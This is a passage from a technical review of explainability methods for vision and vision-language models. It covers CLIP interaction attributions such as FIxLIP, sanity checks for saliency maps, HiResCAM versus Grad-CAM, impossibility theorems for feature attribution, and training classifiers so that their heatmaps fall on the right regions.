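A test with altered captions gives firmer evidence, since it relies on CLIP's output and uses no odd images. The researchers replaced one object in a caption with another plausible one that wasn't in the photograph. CLIP's score fell in 95.2% of the COCO examples, and the total of the table cells linking the replaced word to the original object's box fell in the same share. On a second set of captions, built from templates, the score fell in 89.1% of examples and the cell total in 74.1%. So the table usually shows the effect of a wrong word in the right place, though less reliably on the second set.

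Moeller and colleagues collected the method's worst cases, about 200 examples for each of three models in which less than a fifth of the positive scores lay inside the object's box. About half showed scenes whose objects usually occur together, such as bathrooms, offices and sports grounds. The researchers suspect that CLIP's training does little to make it distinguish such objects. If tennis rackets nearly always appear on tennis courts, a model can find the right caption almost as well by matching "racket" with the court as by matching it with the racket. A map that highlights the court would then be faithful to the model, but the box test would count it as a failure.

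### FIxLIP: hiding patches and words

FIxLIP, by Baniecki and colleagues, also produces a table of pairs but needs no gradients. It treats CLIP's score as a cooperative game, the setting in which Shapley values are defined, with the image patches and text tokens as players. For any set $M$ of players, FIxLIP hides all the others and records CLIP's score $v(M)$. It sets hidden patches to zero after the usual colour normalisation, which gives them an average colour, and the text encoder skips hidden tokens.

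FIxLIP then looks for the simple formula that best predicts all these scores:

$$\hat v(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

Each visible token adds its own term $e_i$, and each visible pair adds an interaction $e_{ij}$. The pairs include a patch with a word, as in the table of Moeller and colleagues, and also two patches or two words, which that table leaves out.

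A number $p$ between 0 and 1 determines which masks count most. FIxLIP minimises

$$\sum_M p^{|M|}(1-p)^{n-|M|}\,\big(v(M) - \hat v(M)\big)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. The weight is the probability of getting mask $M$ if each token stays visible with probability $p$, independently of the others. The best-fitting $e_{ij}$ are called weighted Banzhaf interactions, after a measure of voting power. Each one is the usual difference of four scores (with both tokens, one, the other and neither), averaged over random choices of which other tokens are visible. Shapley values average over random orders instead.

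Suppose CLIP's score rises by 1 only if the words "hot" and "dog" and a patch with a sausage are all visible. The interaction between "dog" and the patch is 1 when "hot" is visible and 0 when it is hidden, so its average is $p$, the probability that "hot" is visible. The average is therefore 0.7 when $p = 0.7$ and 0.3 when $p = 0.3$. Both are correct, but a high $p$ keeps the inputs closer to real photographs and captions, while a low $p$ shows how CLIP responds to a few scattered pieces of them.

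The tables can reveal odd matches. In one example from Baniecki and colleagues, the strongest interaction links the text token "doll" with an image patch where the word "dollar" is printed. CLIP can read some text in images, which seems to have raised the score here for the wrong reason.

### Two million scores from 4,000 encodings

Even with a small CLIP model that splits the image into 49 patches, a 20-token caption gives $2^{69}$ possible masks, so FIxLIP samples them. To save time, it draws image masks and text masks separately, encodes each masked image and text once, and takes the dot product of every image embedding with every text embedding. It can do this because CLIP has separate image and text encoders and each token is masked independently.

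The main experiments use about 2.1 million scores per explanation. By the paper's rule for dividing the work, a 20-token caption needs 3,548 masked images and 592 masked texts. CLIP encodes these 4,140 inputs, and multiplying the encodings of each image-text pair gives the scores. The scores are not independent, because each masked image is used in 592 of them and each masked text in 3,548. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the sampled error is correct on average, but their worst-case bound guarantees only the precision of about 500 independent samples.

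This sampling cut the time for running the model by a factor of more than 20, and the time for the whole explanation by a factor of about 5. FIxLIP is still slow compared with ordinary saliency maps, which take about a second. A larger model with 196 patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs, so the program either first picks the 72 most important patches and text tokens, which leaves 2,556 pairs, or keeps only the 5,880 pairs that combine a patch with a text token.

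Moeller and colleagues' method needs no masks, but it requires the gradient of every component of both embeddings at each of the 50 steps. Baniecki and colleagues ran out of memory when they used its code with the 196-patch model on captions of more than 24 tokens.

### Four photographs in a grid

To compare the methods, Baniecki and colleagues combined four ImageNet photographs into a two-by-two grid, for example of a banana, a cat, a tractor and a ball, and paired it with a text naming one to four of the objects. They count an interaction as correct if it is positive between a word and the photograph it names, or negative between a word and another photograph. The score is the sum of the absolute values of the correct interactions, divided by the same sum for all interactions. The table gives average scores over 500 grids for the CLIP model with 49 patches.

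| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.3$ | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.5$ | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| FIxLIP, $p = 0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| FIxLIP with Shapley interactions | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.92 |

Grad-ECLIP is a first-order method made for CLIP. According to *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026), it weights each patch's features in the last layer by the gradient of CLIP's score, multiplies the result by how well the patch's key matches the class token's query, and sets negative values to zero. It leaves out the softmax because attention in CLIP's last layer usually falls on only a few patches.

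Grad-ECLIP's score of 0.28 is barely above the chance level of 0.25, but the score is a poor measure of the quality of its maps because Grad-ECLIP produces one image map for the whole text. When the same positive map is used for all four words, each patch is right for one word and wrong for the other three, so even a perfect map scores 0.25. The test shows that explaining pairs of inputs requires a second-order method, as the models $f_1$ and $f_2$ already showed in theory.

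The chance level of 0.25 also applies only to maps without negative values. A method that assigned signs at random would score 0.5, because half of its interactions would count as correct wherever they were. Shapley values score 0.37, which is below 0.5. FIxLIP and the method of Moeller and colleagues score well above both levels.

### Why the ranking flips

The order reverses when the researchers remove parts of the input. Baniecki and colleagues used each explanation to choose, for every possible set size, the patches and words that should give the highest score and those that should give the lowest, then ran CLIP on both sets. A better explanation produces a larger gap between the two scores. On 1,000 COCO photographs with captions, FIxLIP clearly did best, and the method of Moeller and colleagues failed to find the right sets. FIxLIP with $p = 0.7$ worked best while at least half of the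 input was visible, and $p = 0.3$ worked best when less was visible.

A small example shows how a method can win one test and lose the other. Take the word "dog" and three patches showing a dog, plain grass and a bright glare. Let $W$, $D$ and $G$ be 1 if the word, the dog and the glare are visible, and 0 if they are hidden. CLIP's score is

$$v = 3DW - 2G$$

so the glare lowers the score for any text, even a blank one, and the grass does nothing. A dual encoder can compute this if one of its text numbers is constant.

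The whole input scores 1. With hidden parts set to 0, the table of Moeller and colleagues gives 3 to the dog patch paired with the word "dog" and 0 to the other two patches, which would get a perfect score on a pointing test. But the table doesn't show whether the grass or the glare should be removed if one patch must be. Hiding the grass leaves the score at 1, while hiding the glare raises it to 3. FIxLIP gives the glare a separate term of −2, which correctly identifies it as the patch to remove.

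Baniecki and colleagues also say the method does poorly because it leaves out the effects of single tokens and the interactions within each input. These omissions don't lower its score on the pointing test, which counts only pairs of a word and a patch. FIxLIP probably loses points on that test because of noise. Small sampling errors on thousands of pairs don't cancel, because the test adds up absolute values.

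The removal test also suits FIxLIP unusually well, because it measures what FIxLIP learns to predict, CLIP's scores for masked inputs, and uses the same fillers. Moeller and colleagues calculate their table from a black image, so the test removes patches differently from how their method assumes. Their method did well in their own removal tests, which change one input and leave the other whole. InteractionLIME beat it on the text side for the LAION model with extra training, but no other method came close to it on the image side.

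Removal tests rely on the assumption that CLIP's scores for fragments show how it handles whole inputs, but some of the fragments are very strange. In one of the paper's examples, the visible caption reads "a man", "a child smiling at a" and "in a", with gaps between. Pointing tests rely on the assumption that CLIP matches a word with the object it names, but the explanation is supposed to show whether it does. The grid is more lenient than a box, because the sky around an aeroplane counts as a match for "plane".

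Pointing at the named object doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful to CLIP, since an object detector with no access to CLIP would beat every method in the table. Agreement with people doesn't prove it either. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses the tables of Moeller and colleagues to predict where people look in a picture as they process a sentence. This makes the tables useful to psychologists, but a table could predict people's gaze and still misrepresent CLIP. Moeller and colleagues don't consider their scores guaranteed to be faithful, partly because of impossibility proofs for attribution methods in general.

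### Cheaper and more readable tables

Several successors appeared in 2026. One of them, METAGAME by Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, turns any first-order map into a table of word-patch pairs. It hides different sets of words, recomputes the image map each time, and calculates each word's Shapley value for each patch. Suppose the dog patch scores 0 with no words, 4 with "dog" alone, 0 with "ball" alone and 3 with both. Then "dog" contributes 4 if added first and 3 if added second, an average of 3.5, and "ball" contributes 0 or −1, an average of −0.5. The two averages add up to 3, the patch's original score.

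With four objects in the grid, varying the text raised Grad-ECLIP's score from 0.25 to 0.84 on the CLIP model with 196 patches, and the score of Chefer and colleagues' relevance maps from 0.25 to 0.90. Moeller and colleagues' method scored 0.86 and FIxLIP 0.79, but both took much longer. So the first-order maps already contained useful information about each word, and varying the text was enough to extract it.

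The same study tested two versions of SigLIP-2, a newer dual encoder from Google. With four objects, Moeller and colleagues' older gradient method scored only 0.48 and 0.46, about what random signs would give, while FIxLIP scored 0.80 and 0.88. The reason for the drop is unclear, but the gradient method's success on CLIP evidently doesn't carry over to every dual encoder. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli call one of their own variants the most faithful for SigLIP-2, but they base this on the pointing test alone.

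ProxySHAP (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026, *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*) reduces the computation FIxLIP needs. It trains decision trees to predict CLIP's scores for masked inputs, then calculates the interactions exactly from the trees. FIxLIP's original regression has to estimate about 2,500 pairs for an input of 72 tokens, which it cannot do reliably from 1,000 scores unless most pairs are negligible. Trees work better with so few scores because they include only the pairs that help predict them. On 200 COCO examples, with between 1,000 and 100,000 runs of CLIP, ProxySHAP beat the regression in the removal test and took about as long. An optional step that corrects the trees' errors made the calculation ten times slower without improving the result.

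Another problem is that text tokens are often fragments of words. BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, may split "saddle embolus", a type of blood clot, into "sad", "dle", "embol" and "us". Hiding "dle" but not "sad" leaves text that makes no sense, and a heatmap for "dle" is of little use to a radiologist. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (Rymarski, Rempała and colleagues, 2026) uses a grammar parser to group the fragments into phrases, so that FIxLIP hides or shows each phrase as a whole.

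On captions of fewer than ten words, grouping improved the removal score from 0.73 to 0.79, a small gain given standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.41. On captions of more than 30 words, the fragments did slightly better. Rymarski and colleagues suggest that the fragments' score is inflated because they track BiomedCLIP's scattered attention to adverbs and background noise, which grouping deliberately leaves out. But if BiomedCLIP responds to adverbs and noise, a faithful explanation has to show that, even if grouped phrases are easier to read.

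## Randomised networks and impossibility proofs: limits shared by all saliency maps

A saliency method could do well on a pointing test even if its maps hardly depended on the network, just as an object detector could. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing trained weights with random ones and checking whether the maps changed. Researchers later found a flaw in Grad-CAM's averaging step and proved that integrated gradients and Shapley values can't be used to answer some common questions about a network. These results come from networks with one input, but they also matter for networks with several.

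### Maps of untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so its map for "bird" should differ from the trained network's map. Adebayo and colleagues usually randomised the weights in steps, from the output layer towards the input, and computed a new map after each step. They also tried randomising one layer at a time while the others kept their trained weights. Their largest network, the ImageNet classifier Inception v3, took 17 steps to randomise. The others were small networks for MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, which contains images of clothes.

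In another test they scrambled the training labels instead of the weights, then trained a network until it got more than 95% of the scrambled labels right, which it could do only by memorising them. If this network's saliency maps look like those of a normally trained network, the maps can't be showing what the normal network learned about which label goes with which digit.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps barely changed even after all the trained weights had been randomised. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced strikingly similar images. These results give reason to doubt Guided Backpropagation's top score on the synthetic tumours of Jin and colleagues.

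Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so with a black baseline a black pixel gets zero from any network, and the shape of the object stays visible. Randomisation did change the signs, so the rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation dropped to about zero almost immediately when it included signs, but stayed high for absolute values.

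Grad-CAM passed less clearly than its reputation suggests. On Inception v3, its maps scored near the top on one measure of visual similarity, along with those of the two methods that failed.

### What the test can't tell

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the task. An MNIST image contains one digit on a black background. A trained network should use the digit, and a random network will also respond to it because the image contains nothing else. Similar maps for the two networks are therefore not evidence against the saliency method.

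They therefore built tasks where the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image consists of two small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, in random positions. The label depends only on the photograph from the espresso's group of classes. In the examples shown, plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both marked only the espresso for a network trained on this task (77% accuracy), but marked both photographs for a random network. Guided Backpropagation therefore passes this test, although Yona and Greenfeld report no scores. The task resembles two-view classification where only one view is needed, except that the network processes both photographs with the same filters, as a single image.

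Noise also does well on the randomisation test, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A common similarity measure, SSIM, compares maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch and includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. For identical patches the factor is 1. For independent noise the covariance is about 0, and so is the factor. A "method" that printed fresh noise for every image would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks look rather like noise, which may be part of the reason they pass.

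Binder and colleagues also compared the test with a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which they replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred copies. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients there, although it does worse than all three when the weights are random.

Part of this conflict comes from the layers that keep their trained weights. If the lower layers don't respond to grass, the layers above can't use it, so a faithful map leaves the grass blank whether or not the upper layers are random. Skip (residual) connections have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should also stay similar. They conclude that the test can show whether random weights affect a map at all, but can't rank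 the methods that pass.

The choice of similarity measure can even reverse the conclusion. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of a vision transformer and compared the maps using several measures. In the last column, two unrelated maps would share about 0.10 of their top patches.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
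| Grad-CAM on tokens | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

Measured by cosine similarity, RISE's maps barely changed when the weights were randomised, but measured by overlap, the new maps were unrelated to the old ones. Smooth maps with only positive values nearly always have a high cosine similarity, so the other two columns are more informative. The paper calls integrated gradients the most clearly sensitive method on every measure, but its own overlap figures contradict this.

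*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies a newer version of the test to satellite images. This version measures how much more complex the map becomes when the weights are random, rather than comparing maps directly. However, it can miss a change in location. If a red area moved from the left lung to the right and stayed the same size, the complexity wouldn't change.

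A method can also be modified to pass the sanity checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) computes each pixel's scores for all labels and sets the pixel's score to zero if the chosen label loses the comparison. With this change, gradient times input passes. The change may well improve the maps, but passing is only a minimum requirement.

### Randomising one branch

For networks with several inputs, a more specific version of the test randomises the weights of only one branch. The expected effect on the maps depends on how the network combines its inputs. The following is reasoning, not a result.

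Suppose a mammogram branch gives $p = 1$, an ultrasound branch gives $q = 2$, and randomising the ultrasound branch's weights changes $q$ to 0.5. If the score is $p + q$, the mammogram's Grad-CAM map should keep its total of 1, because nothing that affects it has changed. A test that requires every map to change would therefore reject a faithful method. If the score is $p + q + pq$, the total of the mammogram's map is $p(1 + q)$, which drops from 3 to 1.5. With a single feature map, however, the pattern stays the same and the usual rescaling removes the difference, so the maps need to be compared before rescaling.

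Randomising only the fusion layers would be a good check on claims that heatmaps show a network integrating its inputs. Suppose a network has two branches, each with one feature map that is active at the tumour and has a random weight. A positive weight leaves the rescaled heatmap identical to the original, while a negative weight leaves it empty because of the ReLU. Both weights would be positive in about a quarter of such networks, so both heatmaps would mark the tumour perfectly even though the fusion layers had learned nothing. Real branches have hundreds of feature maps, so their heatmaps would change more, but the trained branches would still limit where the red areas can be.

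Stacked inputs, such as the four MRI sequences, have no separate branches to randomise. One could instead randomise only the first-layer weights applied to FLAIR. Grad-CAM's single map would probably change, but it still couldn't show that FLAIR was the reason.

The closest published experiment is in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), whose method explains the distance between two embeddings. Its maps lost their structure as soon as the first layer's weights were shuffled, whether the shuffling began at the top or the bottom of the network. The method clearly passes this randomisation test, but the test doesn't separate the effects of two branches.

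### When gradients disagree within a feature map

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can not only blur a map but also highlight places the network didn't use.

In an X-ray network with a single feature map of four cells and a final layer that gives each cell its own weight, each weight is also the slope of the output with respect to that cell.

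| | Tumour | Rib | Printed label | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature value | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Slope | 5 | 0 | −3 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 20 | 0 | −12 | 0 |

The score is 20 + 0 − 12 + 0 = 8. The average slope is (5 + 0 − 3 + 2)/4 = 1, so Grad-CAM multiplies every cell by 1 and colours the tumour, the rib and the label equally. But the rib has no effect on the score, and the label lowers it.

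HiResCAM, the remedy of Draelos and Carin, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each cell by its own slope and then adds up the feature maps:

$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

If a network has one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, these products are the terms that the final layer sums to get the score, apart from a constant. HiResCAM therefore shows exactly how much each cell contributed. This holds for cells in the last feature maps, not for pixels, and each cell's value also depends on its surroundings.

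The problem does not arise in networks that average each feature map before a single fully connected layer, as ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet do. Every cell of a map then has the same slope, so averaging the slopes changes nothing. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM therefore give the same heatmap at the last convolutional layer. For networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG, neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee.

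Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs. They had to modify a ResNet and a DenseNet because the two methods would have given identical maps on the standard versions. They report that HiResCAM's distance from the locations the networks used was 0 for all 20 kinds of object, while Grad-CAM's ranged from 0.63 to 3.03. HiResCAM's zeros follow from the proof, so the experiment in effect measures how far Grad-CAM deviates from HiResCAM.

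Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps. For most kinds of object, they more often found Grad-CAM's map larger, smoother and better focused on the object. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines (31.8% against 29.1% for the ResNet). Its maps were therefore more plausible than HiResCAM's, although they were less faithful. On chest CT scans, Grad-CAM gave the impression that a network had used the heart and the body wall to detect lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM marked the lungs.

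### Averaging within each branch

In a network with several branches, Grad-CAM averages the slopes within each branch separately, so the flaw can affect one branch but not another. The breast cancer network MDL-IIA averages each feature map just before its final layer. The flaw doesn't affect Zhang and colleagues' heatmaps if they took them from that point, but it can if they took them from before the last attention module, because attention may treat the cells of a feature map differently.

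HiResCAM wouldn't correct the double counting of interactions. In the two-branch example with the score $p + q + pq$, each branch averages its feature map, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same maps.

HiResCAM could, however, reveal an interaction that Grad-CAM's averaging hides. Suppose a mammogram's feature map has two active cells, both with the value 4, and the network multiplies them by gates that it computes from the ultrasound image. One ultrasound image sets the gates to 1 and 0, and another sets them to 0 and 1. The average slope is ½ in both cases, so Grad-CAM gives both cells a value of 2 each time. The ultrasound image changes which part of the mammogram counts, but the mammogram's heatmap stays the same. HiResCAM gives 4 and 0 with the first image, and 0 and 4 with the second. This example is also theoretical, as Draelos and Carin tested only networks with one input.

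### Three models with the same attribution

Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't average slopes over a feature map, and they satisfy axioms that many researchers consider essential. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that two of these axioms, completeness and linearity, lead to a different problem. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that each feature in an additive model gets the attribution its own term would get alone.

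The idea is easiest to see with one feature. Let the baseline be 0 and the input $x = 2$, and compare three models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $\min(x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| $\min(x, 3 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 1 in all three cases, so the attribution alone doesn't show whether raising $x$ would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

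The theorem extends this to models with many features. Pick one feature, an example, and two ways the model might respond when that feature changes near the example. A user wants to tell from the attribution which of the two is true. Let the sensitivity be the chance of recognising one behaviour when it is present, and the specificity the chance of recognising the other. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in the worst case

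$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which a coin toss achieves as well.

The impossibility result needs two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously around the example, and the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes in question, as a black image or a set of other patients normally does. Second, the class of models must be rich enough to behave in any chosen way near the example and be piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't, and for them the attributions do reveal the behaviour.

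The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients or Grad-CAM, because neither is complete. Grad-CAM has no comparable guarantee for any of these questions, so falling outside the theorem is no advantage for it.

### Is the worst case relevant?

A theorem about the worst model in a large class is weak evidence about a typical trained network, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and changed features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in nearly all cases, both at telling whether to raise or lower a feature and at finding features that affect the output unusually strongly. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

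The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps than it appears, because each "feature" was a single pixel and people don't read heatmaps to learn what happens if one pixel becomes 10% brighter. The theorem also applies to groups of features, but the experiments don't show how well attributions work for a group such as the pixels of a whole tumour.

A better defence is to ask narrower questions. Sundararajan and colleagues used the function $\min(x, 1)$ to argue for integrated gradients. When $x$ is above 1, their method correctly credits $x$ with the output of 1, and the gradient correctly shows that a small change in $x$ would do nothing. The two methods answer different questions. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient is fully reliable for sufficiently small changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces most failures of attribution methods to a mismatch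 between the method and the question, and recommends that researchers report the baseline and the other choices that define the question.

A more meaningful baseline helps to a limited extent. For a scan that shows a tumour, the ideal baseline might be the same scan without the tumour. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves that a baseline closer to this ideal gives a smaller upper bound on the error of integrated gradients. The proof covers only the bound, so the actual error could still be larger than with a baseline further from the ideal.

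Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model's behaviour directly instead of using attributions. To find out whether a feature matters, they change it at random several times and run the model each time. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the question is whether changing the feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, $n$ runs detect such an effect with a probability of at least $1 - 0.6^n$, which is 92% for five runs, and never produce a false positive. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate about 20,000 runs.

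### Does the output depend on a whole view?

Testing a whole view takes far less computation, because there are only a few views to replace, but one replacement isn't enough. Suppose the score is $p + |q - 1|$, where an ultrasound image gives $q = 2$ and a blank image gives $q = 0$. The second term is 1 in both cases, so blanking the ultrasound image doesn't change the score, and integrated gradients and Shapley values give the image an attribution of 0. Replacing it with another patient's image that gives $q = 1$ lowers the score by 1, so the network does use the ultrasound view.

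Swapping in images from many other patients is therefore a better test than using a single blank image, much as EMAP pairs each text with many images. One swap that changes the output proves that the network depends on the view, but even a hundred swaps with no effect only make that dependence unlikely.

*See or Recall* (2025) applies this kind of test to multimodal language models that answer questions about charts. It poses each question with and without the chart, and with and without anything the model could recall from training. A question passes if the model can answer it correctly from the chart but not from recall, or if the model gets it wrong even with both. The other outcomes fail because of a bias in the model or a problem with recall. The method needs no heatmap, but it can't show which part of a chart the model used.

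Agarwal (2025) argues in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* that researchers should stop relying on a separate map for each input. In the main example, which is hypothetical, a classifier receives a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes, but ignores the X-ray and relies on the phrase "common cold". One map still marks the lungs and another marks words in the notes, so the network seems to have used both. Rescaled Grad-CAM maps can easily mislead in this way.

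Agarwal proposes three criteria for better explanations, and the one meant to catch this failure doesn't work as written. Let $\Delta f_m$ be the change in the output when input $m$ is blank, and $\Delta E_m$ the change in that input's explanation. The criterion requires constants $\alpha_m > 0$ and $\beta_m \ge 0$ such that

$$\Delta E_m \ge \alpha_m\,\Delta f_m - \beta_m$$

for all inputs. If the output is a probability, $\Delta f_m$ is at most 1. With both constants set to 1, the right side is never positive, so every explanation method passes. Fixing the constants in advance would solve this, but not the problem in the X-ray example. There $\Delta f_m$ is 0, and the inequality puts no upper limit on how much importance the map may give to the ignored X-ray. Agarwal does write that the explanation should hardly change in such a case, which would require a second inequality.

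Another criterion is that keeping only the highlighted parts of an input should preserve the output, and removing them should change it. This criterion is unreliable when the inputs are redundant. If the X-ray and the notes each suffice for a diagnosis of pneumonia, removing the evidence from one of them changes nothing, so a correct map fails the second test. Testing all four combinations of present and absent inputs would expose the redundancy. The remaining criterion is stability, which means that small changes to the input that don't affect the output shouldn't change the explanation much.

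Redundant inputs also make it hard to say which one matters more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it decides every pair. Two equally accurate models may rely on different features, so a faithful ranking has to change from one to the other. The two mammogram views usually show the same tumour, and a network could plausibly rely more on one view after one training run and more on the other after the next. Each trained network would still have a correct answer, but "the CC view matters more for this task" might be true of only a single run, and researchers would have to retrain the network several times to find out.

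### Training the heatmap

If a heatmap marks the wrong region, developers can train the network until it marks the right one. Faruqui and Dubey (2026) do this in *Learning from the Right Regions*, using 15,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists drew boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. During training, they compute a Grad-CAM map for each abnormality in an image, keep the values that are at least half of the maximum, and penalise the share that lies outside the boxes for that abnormality. The network minimises

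$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty doesn't require the map to fill the box, because a box usually contains healthy tissue as well. The table compares networks trained without the penalty and with $\alpha = 1$.

| Network | Share of the map inside the boxes | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
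| EfficientNet-B1 (convolutional) | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 |

The maps became much more plausible, and most of the gain came with the smallest penalty, $\alpha = 0.1$. Three of the four networks also classified slightly better, but Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be chance. All the images also came from the same collection. A network that no longer relies on artefacts should have its greatest advantage on images from other hospitals, where the artefacts differ.

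Faruqui and Dubey acknowledge that their study doesn't establish whether the maps became more faithful. They used Grad-CAM both to train the networks and to measure the result, and a network can lower the penalty without changing what it relies on. Suppose a feature map has the value 4 at a printed label outside the box and 0 in three other cells, with slopes of 3 at the label and −1 elsewhere. The label adds 12 to the score, but Grad-CAM weights the feature map by its average slope, which is 0, so the label doesn't appear in the saliency map. A faint activation inside the box in another feature map is then enough to reduce the penalty to zero.

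EfficientNet can't hide evidence in this way, because it averages its last feature maps, which makes all the slopes in a map equal. Its earlier layers could still carry information about the label into the cells inside the box. Transformers can do this even more easily, since attention connects distant patches directly. Nobody knows whether the trained networks did any of this. Covering everything outside the boxes, or adding a misleading label there, would show whether their predictions had come to depend less on the surroundings.

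*CAMAL* (2026) also tests the network's output. It trains a network's attention to match outlines of the relevant objects, then removes and inserts pixels in order of attention. The network's confidence responded more strongly to these changes than with an earlier training method, which *CAMAL* interprets as more faithful attention. This is better evidence than overlap with a box, but removing the object would lower the confidence of almost any good classifier. The result may therefore partly reflect attention moving onto the object while the network uses the same evidence as before. Removing the outlined objects from the images given to both networks would help to separate these explanations.

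With two views, a penalty like Faruqui and Dubey's might also not apply when the network barely uses one of them. They rescale each heatmap separately, so a view that contributes almost nothing to the score could still have a bright red area inside its box and incur no penalty. Training would then produce two convincing heatmaps from a network that effectively uses one view. This is a prediction, because their study had only one image per patient, but swapping the second view between patients would easily test it.
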